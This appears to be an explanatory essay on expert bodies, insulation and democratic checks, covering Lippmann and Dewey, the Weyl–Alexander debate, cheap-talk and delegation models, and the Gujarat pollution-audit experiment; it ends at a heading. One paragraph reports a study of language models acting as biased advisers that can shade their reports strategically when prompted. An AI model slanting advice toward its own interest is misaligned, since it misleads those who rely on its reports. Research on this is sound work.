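# Expert Institutions and Democratic Checks: Can Insulated Bodies Keep Their Findings Honest?

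## Why expert bodies are insulated, and why critics distrust them

An expert body is an organisation, such as a laboratory, forecasting office, auditor or testing centre, whose job is to find out facts and report them. Governments, courts and companies use these bodies to answer questions that most people cannot answer themselves, for example how much soot a factory emits, whether two fingerprints match, or how large next year's deficit will be. Experts whom politicians can punish have a reason to say what those politicians want to hear, but if nobody can punish them, they may say whatever suits them. Most rules that ease one of these problems make the other worse.

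Much of the debate over insulated expert bodies has been about technocracy. According to Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, the American inventor William H. Smyth coined the word in 1919 for rule by scientists and engineers. It has since come to mean, more loosely, leaving much of policy to unelected people who hold their posts because of their technical training. An expert body need not have such power; a weather office, for example, makes no policy. But a finding often settles the decision that follows it, so the debate also covers bodies that only report.

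### What a bent result is

Insulation means rules that protect an expert body from pressure, such as fixed terms, its own budget, the right to publish and limits on dismissal. A simple example is a school sending exam scripts to markers in another town, whom neither the headteacher nor the parents can reach. A democratic check is the power of people outside the body to question, correct or replace it. Elections, legislatures, courts, a free press and rival experts all serve as checks, and so does a parent's right to demand a second marking.

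An expert body is captured when it serves those it ought to judge. A house surveyor who gets most of his work through estate agents, for example, soon learns that they prefer reports that mention little damp. Kling, in *Some Problems with Technocracy*, writes that special interests corrupt regulators and that clever firms will game even an honest regulator's rules. Government can also capture a body, as when a statistics office flatters the ministry whose record it measures.

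Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion one wants while believing oneself fair. Supporters of two football teams can watch the same tackle and sincerely disagree about whether it was a foul, each siding with their own team. Experts do this too, and psychologists have tested it in experiments on professional expert witnesses.

A bent result is a finding that departs from the evidence in the direction of the finder's interest, whether or not the finder knows it. For example, a dieter weighs herself every morning. When the number is high, she moves the scale to a flatter bit of floor and tries again; when it is low, she writes it down. Every figure in her notebook is a real reading, but together they understate her weight. This differs from honest error, such as a worn spring that puts the scale a kilo out whatever she hopes to see, and from fraud, which would be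 writing down a number the scale never showed.

Fraud leaves a false statement to find, but a bent result can look exactly like an honest error in a single report. Telling them apart usually takes a series of reports and a second, independent measurement of the same things, called a back-check, to show whether the mistakes tend to favour whoever made the finding.

Experts can disagree without any of them distorting the evidence. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, the Oslo scholars Holst and Molander argue in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* that the facts in a hard case may support different conclusions, and that competent, conscientious people will weigh them differently. Outsiders struggle to tell this kind of dispute from one driven by somebody's interest, since they seldom know enough to judge the arguments directly.

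### Where a finding can bend without a false statement

Holst and Molander use the regulation of a toxic substance to show how many choices come before and after the measuring. For example, someone has to decide whether the study counts only economic costs or also how the exposure falls on different groups. A laboratory can answer the narrower question without error and still miss the worst of the harm.

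The method also involves choices. Someone has to pick the indicators that stand for "health" or "the environment" and decide how many studies, and of what kind, are enough to establish an effect. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that this last choice depends on how serious a mistake would be. If wrongly clearing a substance seems worse than wrongly banning it, a scientist should require less evidence of harm. This reasoning is proper, but a scientist with a stake in the answer can also use it to justify a standard of evidence that favors the answer they want.

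Staffing can influence findings less visibly. Whoever appoints a panel may not need to instruct it, because economists arrive with commitments for or against markets, and a theoretical approach can favour some options before anyone has looked at data. Appointments can also favour confident experts, as well as those with particular opinions. Moore, discussing Jeffrey Friedman's book *Power Without Knowledge*, reports Friedman's view that the demand for predictions pushes experts to overstate how sure they are. Friedman's larger complaint is about what he calls radical ignorance, meaning that experts do not know what they do not know. This is a form of honest error, since it requires no self-interest.

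The next choice is how to word the finding. "No evidence of harm" and "too few studies to tell" may both be true of the same evidence, but they will produce different headlines. The last choice is whether to publish at all. In *Public Opinion*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) recalled an American ambassador who admitted that his reports to Washington contained only news that would please people there. Each report may have been accurate, but the omissions made them worthless as a whole.

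Politicians can use all these points too. Holst and Molander note that politicians and their officials use expertise selectively, to justify decisions they have already made or simply to look competent. A minister who sets the question, appoints the panel and shelves the report does not need to change its text.

### Lippmann's bureaus and Dewey's objection

Lippmann's case for insulation still looks modern. He had concluded that newspapers could not supply citizens with reliable facts about a society as large as the United States, and that somebody else would have to. He proposed a permanent intelligence bureau (meaning information, not spying) for each of the ten departments then represented in the Cabinet. Each bureau would be independent of both the department's head and the congressional committees that dealt with the department.

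He thought independence depended on funds, tenure and access to the facts. A politician who could cut off the money, dismiss the staff or close the files would control the staff. So a trust fund might pay for a minimum staff, with further money rising on a sliding scale tied to the department's budget. Staff would hold their posts for life, with pensions and sabbaticals, and could be dismissed only after a trial by professional colleagues. The law would entitle them to examine all papers and question any official. Congress could still abolish a bureau by repealing its charter, but it would have to do so openly.

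The experts he wanted to protect "will remain human beings", he wrote; they will enjoy power and be tempted to pass on only the facts they think appropriate. His safeguard was to separate the staff who investigate from the staff who execute, with different recruitment, chiefs and, if possible, funds. He thought an expert should not care which decision follows from a report, because one who cares too much begins to see what he wishes to see. This separation is a good safeguard against an expert's interest in policy, but it does little about his interest in his own institution and past work. An investigator who is indifferent to tariff policy can still care a great deal about the bureau's budget or a forecast he signed last year.

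In one of Lippmann's illustrations, a complaint about experts goes to other experts. At an imagined conference on steel wages, the company's and the workers' representatives both reject the government's price statistics. The chairman lets the figures stand and tells both sides to appeal to the standing committee of the federated intelligence bureaus. The public cannot in most cases judge the facts themselves. Its part is to watch whether anyone considered the relevant facts and whether the interested groups got a hearing.

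The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), acknowledging a debt to him and agreeing with much of what he wrote. Dewey held that experts should discover and make known the facts on which policy depends, while ordinary people need only be able to judge what those facts mean for their common concerns. But he denied that experts could keep doing this well if they were cut off from everyone else. They would become a class "with private interests and private knowledge", and he thought private knowledge of social matters was no knowledge at all. He compared the public to a man wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to mend it. Dewey believed much of the value of voting lay in the discussion that must come before it, which brings such troubles to light.

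Private interests and private knowledge are separate faults in experts. The argument that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches shows that isolated experts will miss things, but not that they will slant what they do find. Consultation helps experts who lack knowledge, but experts with something to protect can consult widely and still write the same report. Guarding against that requires someone else who is able to check their findings.

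Later writers cast the exchange between Lippmann and Dewey as technocracy against democracy. Bernard, in a paper on the debate, calls this a misreading and follows the scholars Michael Schudson and Sue Curry Jansen in dating it to the 1980s. Lippmann's and Dewey's texts support Bernard's objection. Lippmann wanted bureaus to inform elected representatives and leave the decisions to them, and Dewey also wanted expert inquiry. They disagreed about whether the public has anything to tell the experts.

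### Why majorities tie their own hands

Lippmann's plan required Congress to give up a power. Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer, writing in ProMarket in 2025, argue that a majority might do this as insurance. Suppose 100 voters face two policies. Policy A is worth 11 to 60 of them and nothing to the other 40, while policy B is worth 10 to everyone. A majority vote picks A, which yields 660 in total. An official who maximises total welfare picks B, which yields 1,000. Letting the official decide leaves each of the 60 only one point worse off.

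Gratton and Edenhofer stop there, but their example can be extended. Suppose a voter now in the majority has a probability *p* of still being there next time, and will otherwise be among the 40. That voter's expected payoff is 11*p* under majority rule, compared with a certain 10 if the official decides. Delegation has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent, so even a fairly secure majority may want it.

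Whether delegation to experts lasts depends on how secure majorities are. Where majorities change often and officials do not keep favouring the same group, each majority leaves the delegation in place. Where one group expects to keep its majority, it delegates almost nothing. Between these extremes, if the same issue stays at the centre of politics, Gratton and Edenhofer expect cycles in which an insecure majority gives power to experts and a later one that dislikes the results takes it back. They interpret the mass layoffs and budget cuts of Donald Trump's second administration as one such reversal. Moore describes a related cycle in which populists and technocrats react to each other's excesses and so confirm each other's fears.

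The model assumes that officials maximise welfare, which its makers call idealised and perhaps too optimistic. Even under that assumption, a backlash can arise against experts who have done nothing wrong, so a political attack on an expert body is poor evidence that its findings are distorted. The body's protected status is also poor evidence that it is honest, since the majority that granted the protection had its own reasons for doing so. The model concerns bodies with power over policy. A body that only reports threatens a majority less, though a government that may soon be in opposition has a similar reason to want statistics that its successor cannot manipulate.

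### Weyl against technocracy

The best-known recent version of this dispute began with the economist Glen Weyl's *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019). Weyl argues that a formal model must leave out most of the world to be useful, and that what it leaves out tends to be what its makers have never experienced, because they are a small and unrepresentative group. He adds that they also control what counts as valid work, so criticism made in other terms does not reach them.

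Weyl predicts three biases from this. The experts will overlook gaps that do not hurt people like themselves, treat contestable political assumptions as technical, and defend conduct that serves their own interests, using technical language to obscure it. He thinks all three grow worse as the group becomes more insulated, even when its members mean well. Weyl shares Dewey's worry but separates the two faults more clearly. The first bias is a kind of ignorance, while the third is the one that distorts their findings.

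His historical cases include the Soviet famine in Ukraine in the 1930s, Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York, Oscar Niemeyer's Brasília, the privatisation of Eastern Europe, and the regulators who missed the build-up to the 2008 crash. The famine is an odd example for his argument. By his account (historians still dispute how far Stalin intended the deaths), the planners mistook early warnings for nationalist sabotage and punished the people who brought them, so the warnings stopped. The planners were cut off, but the people who had the facts were exposed to severe political punishment, which insulation is meant to prevent.

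Weyl would keep experts, but he asks them to weigh three qualities in whatever they design: optimality (how well it performs by the model's own measure), fidelity (how accurately the model represents the world) and legibility (how easily outsiders can understand and criticise it). He says technocrats pursue optimality, tolerate concern for fidelity and ignore legibility, and that much of his own book, *Radical Markets*, has the same fault.

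### Alexander's reply

Weyl had singled out the rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, as an extreme case. One of its best-known members, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021). He complained that critics of planning always bring up Soviet farms, Brasília and Moses. His own examples were compulsory vaccination, which drew tens of thousands of protesters in nineteenth-century England, along with court-ordered school desegregation, the American interstate highways and the coronavirus lockdowns. All of them overrode popular resistance, and he thought them largely good decisions. The United States had left climate change to democratic politics, and he did not think the result reflected well on that approach.

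He then checked the cases against Weyl's own definition, which covers experts selected on merit for their training in formal methods. Moses had no formal training in planning, and nobody chose the Soviet leadership on merit. Niemeyer followed an aesthetic rather than building one modernist village and one ordinary village, comparing them and scaling up the better one. This objection is strong, because if those failures came from people who skipped the formal methods, they are weak evidence about people who use them.

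Alexander thought the word "technocracy" combined several questions, and he separated five: planning from above against growth from below, fixed mechanism against human judgement, autocracy against democracy, expert against popular opinion, and whether planners consult the people a plan affects. Mechanism interested him most. He valued formal rules because they constrain the people who apply them. Someone writing a rule for drawing compact electoral districts might choose hexagons over pentagons for partisan reasons but could gain only a little, whereas a party committee with full discretion can shape every boundary. Anyone can also inspect a rule, unlike an intuition. He added evidence from medicine, where a statistical rule for diagnosing psychosis beat doctors' judgement, and usually still beat doctors who were given the rule and were free to depart from it.

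He also asked what the alternative is. Suppose the US Food and Drug Administration has drafted a plan to regulate cigarettes and wants democratic feedback. Should it put a suggestion box outside the office, invite some smokers in at random, or assume that having a director appointed by elected politicians is enough? In the San Francisco Bay Area, he wrote, careful consultation on planning mostly leads to the answer that nobody should build anything. People who exercise a democratic check have interests of their own, in this case as neighbouring homeowners.

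### Weyl's answer, and what the two left open

In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew the rationalists less well than he should have, and that some of his facts and characterisations were limited or wrong. He said he was not an enemy of mechanisms, since designing them was his career, and that the essay had been as much self-criticism as attack. But he stood by his examples. He maintained that desegregation came out of decades of activism by the communities concerned. He judged that Taiwan had handled the coronavirus best, and said that its digital minister, Audrey Tang, had deliberately worked in a different spirit from the Silicon Valley rationalists. He called "mechanism" the name that one group gives to its own way of reasoning when it wants to claim that it alone is unbiased.

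Observers were divided in unexpected ways. *On Scott contra Weyl* criticized Alexander for using poor examples and attacking some straw men, but agreed with him that evidence-based policy is needed. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat* accused Weyl himself of technocracy, citing his part in a Harvard plan for managing the pandemic.

Weyl did not say what the Food and Drug Administration should do once it finishes its plan. He wrote of public communication across lines of difference as an aim, but gave no procedure for it. He did not argue that Moses or Niemeyer fit his definition, or address the medical evidence. Even if every method belongs to some group, one method may still be less biased than another, and people can test which is.

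Alexander did not address the claim that matters most for expert bodies, that an insulated group will protect itself with technical language. Weyl's essay had given an example, alleging that radio spectrum auctions had become so complicated that outsiders could not follow them, and that the big payouts went to people who could game the rules, often auction experts on friendly terms with the designers. Weyl later complained that Alexander's reply had ignored this. The example damages the argument for mechanisms, which relies on people being able to inspect the rule. Any voter can see on a map whether a district is compact, but very few can audit a spectrum auction, and those few may be looking for work from the people who run it.

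Both men also argued mostly about who should decide, but the trouble often lies in who reports. A court ruling on schools and a road-building programme are poor guides to whether a laboratory will bias its readings. Both men also chose their cases knowing how they had turned out, so the cases can show that experts sometimes fail and sometimes succeed, but not how often. Neither had a back-check, which compares how far protected experts stray from the truth with how far experts stray when someone can pressure them. Where such comparisons exist, they are better evidence than more examples like Brasília.

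### Five questions to put to any expert body

Five narrower questions are more useful than asking whether a body is independent, because a body can be free of its minister's control but under the control of its clients.

1. **Who chooses the expert?** A party that can pick among honest experts with known leanings has little need of a dishonest one. It also matters whether the choice happens once, for a long term, or afresh for every case.

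2. **Who pays?** Lippmann feared annual grants from a jealous legislature. A private client who can take next year's business elsewhere has the same hold.

3. **Who can re-measure?** Agreement among experts is worth something only if they reached it independently, as Holst and Molander stress, following the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A second expert therefore needs access to the original samples, data or machines, and not just to the first expert's report. The economist Roger Koppl has built a theory of expert failure largely around what happens when one expert has no rivals.

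4. **Who can publish?** The body may need the right to publish over a minister's objection, and outsiders need the right to publish about the body. Openness has a price: Holst and Molander cite evidence that an audience can make deliberation worse, and some scholars would keep experts' discussions closed while opening the information behind them.

5. **Who can dismiss the expert, and for what?** For-cause protection, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, keeps an official safe after an unwelcome finding. It also keeps in place an official whose findings are bent, unless somebody can prove misconduct, and a bent result need not involve any. Lippmann would have left the verdict to professional colleagues, who know enough to judge the work and may share the interest that bent it.

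## When theory favours letting a biased expert decide

Experts whose interests differ from the public's may still know far more about a question than anyone else. A government can take their advice, ignore it, or let them decide. In the best known of the simple models economists use to compare these options, a slightly biased expert does less damage by deciding than by advising. Other models compare officials who face re-election with officials whom nobody can remove.

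### Why nobody believes an exact report

Suppose a town council must decide how high to build a flood wall. Its engineer knows the right height and the councillors do not. A flood would ruin her reputation, and the money for the concrete comes from someone else's budget, so she wants the wall slightly higher than the councillors would if they knew what she knows.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this problem. In its simplest version, the right decision is a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert sees θ, but the decision-maker must choose an action *a*, here the height of the wall, without seeing θ. The decision-maker loses (*a* − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The expert wants the action to equal θ + *b*, where *b* is her bias, and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)². Both sides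 know *b*. The expert can say anything, nobody can verify it, and her choice of message affects the losses only through the action chosen. She faces no rival advocate, and no scoring rule pays her for accuracy.

Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the right height is 0.40. If the councillors believed every figure they heard, the engineer would report 0.45 and get the wall she wants. They know this, so they subtract 0.05 from whatever she reports. She foresees the subtraction and reports 0.50, they foresee that, and so on. Exact reports cannot work, because she would always gain by naming a slightly higher figure.

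Vague reports can be credible. If the engineer may say only "low", "middle" or "high", she can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, and the council might then build far higher than even she wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the expert in effect reports only which interval θ lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed mistakes in the proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem itself was correct.

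### What the vagueness costs

The intervals must be set so that the engineer has no reason to claim a neighbouring one. When θ falls exactly on a cut-off, her ideal height must therefore be halfway between the midpoints of the intervals on either side, which are the two heights the council would choose. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the position of cut-off number *i* for *N* intervals as *i*/*N* + 2*bi*(*i* − *N*).

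With *b* = 0.05 and three intervals, the cut-offs are about 0.13 and 0.47, and the council responds to the three messages with heights of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. An engineer who sees 0.133 would like 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300, so she is indifferent between the two lowest messages. A fourth message is impossible because the lowest interval would need a negative length. Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that, in general, *N* messages require *b* to be smaller than 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)).

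The top interval covers more than half the range. Everyone knows the engineer likes high walls, so her advice is least precise when she calls for one.

An interval of length *L* leaves the council with an average squared error of *L*²/12. Weighted by how often each of the three intervals occurs, the average is about 0.016. With no advice, the council builds to 0.5 and expects a squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the engineer decide, she builds 0.05 too high every time, so the squared error is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error with advice. Her bias makes her advice vague, and the council loses more from that vagueness than it would from letting her build too high.

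The same arithmetic gives the following expected squared errors for other biases. Ignoring the expert always costs 0.083.

| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Council takes advice | Expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | talk conveys nothing | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | talk conveys nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |

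The figures for advice assume that the engineer and the councillors use as many messages as they can. Advice may work less well than this, since an engineer who expects the councillors to ignore her has no reason to say anything useful.

Once *b* reaches 0.25, the engineer's advice conveys no information, so the council must either ignore her or obey her. At 0.3, obeying her gives the council a loss of 0.09, which is more than its expected loss from building to 0.5 without asking. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.29.

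In 2002, the economist Wouter Dessein showed that full delegation beats advice when both sides know the bias and the conflict is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026, *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*). In the flood-wall example, the expected loss from advice is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. With two or more messages, the second term is at least *b*², which is the expected loss from delegation. So whenever the engineer's advice is at all informative, letting her decide is better.

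Whether the councillors should let a biased engineer decide depends on how large the bias is relative to their own uncertainty, so they may have reason to delegate a new problem but not a familiar one. A bias of 0.05 is small when θ could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. But if the councillors already knew θ to within a range of 0.1, guessing the middle of that range would give them an expected loss of only about 0.0008, and they should not hand over the decision to an engineer whose bias produces a loss of 0.0025.

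The council could also let the engineer choose any height up to a ceiling, rather than hand over the whole decision. By a short calculation, the best ceiling is 1 − *b* as long as *b* is below one half. With a bias of 0.3, the ceiling is 0.7, so the engineer builds to the height she prefers when the right height is below 0.4 and to the ceiling otherwise. The expected squared error is then 0.054, compared with 0.083 for ignoring her and 0.09 for unlimited delegation. Dessein's warning about large biases therefore applies to unlimited delegation. Jain and Roy give a fiscal version, in which a rule caps a spending agency's budget according to an official economic forecast.

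### Advisers who reveal more than they should

All these figures depend on the assumption that the expert exploits her position as shrewdly as possible. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested a related situation in a laboratory, with volunteers playing managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four states applied. In three of them, both players wanted the same project. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, another paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and a compromise paid each 80. The manager could either choose a project after hearing the worker's message or let the worker choose from all or some of the projects.

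Workers mostly told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages when interests conflicted. Messages carried more information than the simplest equilibria allow, and managers often made the decision themselves. Managers who delegated banned more projects as conflict became more likely, which is optimal in theory, but the choice between delegating and listening showed no clear trend. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of trusting managers may explain the honest messages. If some managers simply believe what they are told, even a calculating worker gains by keeping messages informative for the cases where interests agree.

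AI systems have gone further in the same direction. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight language models the expert's role in the Crawford and Sobel game. With a bias of 0.12, equilibrium advice would score 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full revelation), but the models' messages scored about 0.82. A model typically stated θ plus its bias, *b*, so a listener who knows this habit can subtract *b* and recover θ exactly. That listener loses nothing by taking advice, but still loses *b*² by delegating. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory predicts, the reasoning models named a correct one in 20 to 99 per cent of messages. They could play strategically, but mostly did so only when the prompt pointed them to it.

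This weakens the case for delegation where experts are more candid than the theory assumes. But the extra candour helps only listeners who know roughly how much to correct for the expert's bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted their listener to many messages paired with the true answers, which a minister reading one report does not have.

### Officials who want to keep their jobs

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert cannot lose her post. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, study how the threat of losing office affects an official who has the power to decide. They call officials who face re-election "politicians" and those who do not, including appointed bureaucrats with secure posts, "judges".

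In their model, an official chooses between a popular and an unpopular option in each of two periods. The popular option is right with probability *p*, which is at least one half and rises with how much voters know about the issue. The official knows which option is right. With probability π, also at least one half, she shares the voters' aims, and otherwise she wants the opposite of what is good for them. She gains *G* from choosing the option she prefers and *R* from each period in office, and she weights next period's gains by β. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, combines these into δ = β(*G* + *R*)/*G*, which measures how much a second term is worth to her compared with having her way now.

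Suppose first that voters cannot find out before the election whether her decision was right. If δ is above 1, she chooses the popular option whatever she knows, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. Her expertise is wasted, and the election also achieves nothing, because good and bad officials behave alike, so voters cannot tell them apart.

On a technical question, the probability that voters are right, *p*, might be 0.6, and the probability that an official's own preferences lead to the right decision, π, might be 0.8. Voters who decide for themselves can expect 2*p*, or 1.2, right decisions out of two. An official whom nobody can remove follows her own preferences and gives them 2π, or 1.6. A pandering politician follows opinion in the first period and her own preferences in the second, which gives them *p* + π, or 1.4. On a familiar question where *p* is 0.9 and π is only 0.6, voters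 would do best to decide for themselves and worst to appoint an official they cannot remove.

Elections do better when δ is below 1. The official then acts on her own preferences, and voters re-elect her if she chose the popular option, which is some evidence that she shares their aims. In the technical example, this yields about 1.63 right decisions, barely more than the 1.6 from an official with a secure post, because popularity is a weak sign of being right when *p* is 0.6.

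Feedback makes a larger difference. Let *q* be the probability that voters learn before the election whether the first decision was right. If δ*q* is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which even an official with the opposite aims makes the right first choice, because she fears that voters will find out. The expected number of right decisions rises to 1 + π, or 1.8 in the technical example, which is higher than under any of the other arrangements. If an official values office as much as having her way (*R* = *G*) and β is 0.8, then δ is 1.6 and *q* must exceed 0.625.

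Expert bodies can raise *q*. Maskin and Tirole mention independent evaluation boards such as the US General Accounting Office, which examine elected officials' performance but don't share their power. They suggest that such a board should not face voters, because it might pander too. They also point out that its reports are useful only if voters can remove the official it judges. This is close to Lippmann's plan, in which protected investigators report on people whom others can dismiss, but it relies on the board to report what it finds.

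### Which decisions suit an official with a secure post

Maskin and Tirole favour officials with secure posts when voters know little about the question, feedback is slow and the facts are expensive to discover. Suppose investigating costs the official *c*, and being right is worth *G* to her. Without investigating, she can pick the popular option and be right with probability *p*, so investigating is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* exceeds *c*. A politician needs a stronger reason to investigate, since acting on an unpopular finding may lose her the election, and she would rather spend the money on opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole also favour secure posts where a majority is likely to seriously harm a minority.

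They would leave the most important decisions to politicians or to voters. When a decision matters greatly to the official, *G* is large compared with the rewards of office, so she is less likely to pander. They would also give officials with secure posts narrower powers, since voters cannot replace those officials based on what their decisions reveal.

The model also gives a reason to limit terms. With π at 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance that a single official serving both periods has the wrong aims. If two officials are chosen independently, one for each period, the chance that both have the wrong aims is 4 per cent. The expected number of right decisions is the same, but voters who dislike risk would prefer two officials, unless a newcomer takes too long to learn the job.

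Some evidence suggests that elections change what officials do. Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that people file employment-discrimination charges at a higher rate in American states whose judges face re-election. They also cite Besley and Stephen Coate, who found lower retail electricity prices in states that elect their regulators. Neither result shows which officials decided correctly. Low electricity prices may mean that a regulator resisted the power companies, or that she pleased voters by keeping prices too low to cover proper maintenance.

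Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, assume that bureaucrats care about their careers. In their model, results depend on the official's effort and ability, and sometimes on luck. A bureaucrat wants her professional peers to think she is as able as possible, whereas a politician needs only to do well enough to win. If officials differ widely in ability, good results are strong evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat works harder to produce them. The politician works less hard because her effort then has less influence on whether she wins.

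They conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where nobody knows whether the official has the ability. In Britain, for example, politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it. They admit that foreign policy fits less well, because ability there is just as uncertain, yet politicians usually stay in charge.

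When the task is dividing money, a politician who has to please two voters out of three can give each of them half and the third nothing. He can also put in less effort, because the minority's share helps to pay for the majority's support. A bureaucrat does better if she can be told to divide the money fairly and trusted to do so. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani of two Indian commissions that distribute money among the states, in which the non-political one kept more closely to the stated aims of equity. They add that politicians will want to keep such tasks whatever voters prefer. The 2004 version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* favours politicians where flexibility is valuable or policy must compensate losers, as long as small, powerful interests have little at stake.

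The career motive is reassuring only if someone other than the bureaucrat measures her results. Alesina and Tabellini assume that everyone can observe them. A bureaucrat who reports on her own results can appear competent by working harder or by choosing flattering measurements, and the second may be easier.

### When protection changes the bias

Dessein's comparison holds the expert's bias, *b*, constant when the council delegates the decision instead of taking advice, but protecting the expert from dismissal could change that bias. Suppose the engineer has a bias of 0.05 while she only advises and the council can dismiss her. If she receives both the decision and a secure post, the council gains only if her bias stays below about 0.126, the square root of 0.016. At 0.15, the squared error would be 0.0225, and the council would have done better to keep taking her advice.

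Recruitment could produce such a drift. An engineering department that chooses its own staff may prefer applicants who share its caution, and each intake then helps to choose the next. Habit could add to the drift if engineers stop hearing from the people who pay for the concrete. Weyl predicted that insulated groups would become more biased in this way, but the models here leave this process out. Maskin and Tirole treat officials as random draws from a pool and leave other ways of nominating judges to future research. Better feedback, they observe, improves the pool of candidates by making office less rewarding for people with the wrong aims, but a post that nobody can take away does not discourage such people.

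Giving an expert the decision may also change what he chooses to learn. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who holds the decision learns which action is best for himself and takes it. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount self-serving information, so in some cases he learns things that are equally useful to both. Advice then works better than delegation, the reverse of Dessein's result.

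An expert's bias can vary with circumstances even if the job stays the same. Jain and Roy consider a spending agency that always wants a larger budget than the treasury does, and wants it most when the economy is growing. When an independent forecasting office accurately forecasts growth, the agency has more to gain from exaggerating, so the treasury can believe less of what the agency reports about local conditions.

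Often the decision-maker does not know the expert's bias, *b*. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that Dessein's result may fail when the bias depends on something only the expert knows, because advice can then become more informative. Uncertainty about the bias also raises the average loss from delegation, because the loss rises with the square of the bias. If an engineer is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.2, letting her decide produces an average loss of 0.02, twice the loss when her bias is known to be 0.1.

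The threat of dismissal can also create bias. If a mayor wants a cheap wall before an election and can sack the engineer, the engineer may aim 0.1 too low, whereas she would aim 0.05 too high if her post were secure. Protection would then cut the squared error from her decisions from 0.01 to 0.0025. The council would need back-checks on walls she has already designed to find out which kind of engineer it has.

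## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the examiner

In 2009 four economists began back-checks of this kind on the private auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. They worked with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which oversees some 20,000 plants. They changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half of 473 plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

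### A market for clean reports

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because the board's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Every year, each plant in the most polluting classes had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to both the plant and the board.

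The court saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

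Auditors, officials and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The board considered them useless for enforcement and gave them only a formal review. Industry then lost a court case to have the audits abolished, in which it argued that the board was not following up on them.

The readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney smoke, show that plants under the old system were paying for false passes. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at these plants reported 93 per cent of readings within the limit and 73 per cent in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19 per cent of readings fell in that band and 59 per cent were over the limit. These results ruled out the possibility that the auditors' readings bunched below the limit because plants cleaned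 their smoke just enough to pass, or because a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants already were.

The back-checks also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. An auditor gains nothing by making a clean plant look borderline. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a figure just under the limit was the cheapest to report, because a very low reading needs proper sampling. Much of the misreporting was therefore invention, which is closer to fraud than to motivated reasoning. A reform that stops it might not work on experts who believe their own reports.

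### The four changes

The experiment randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and kept 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system had four parts.

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.

2. **A fixed fee from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained. The money came from funds raised for the study, and the fee covered the cost of a real audit plus a small margin.

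3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they did not compete for these clients.

4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

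To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. Random errors tend to cancel out in such an average, while a consistent bias towards low readings remains.

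Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results affected neither their pay nor the board's decisions.

### Fewer false reports

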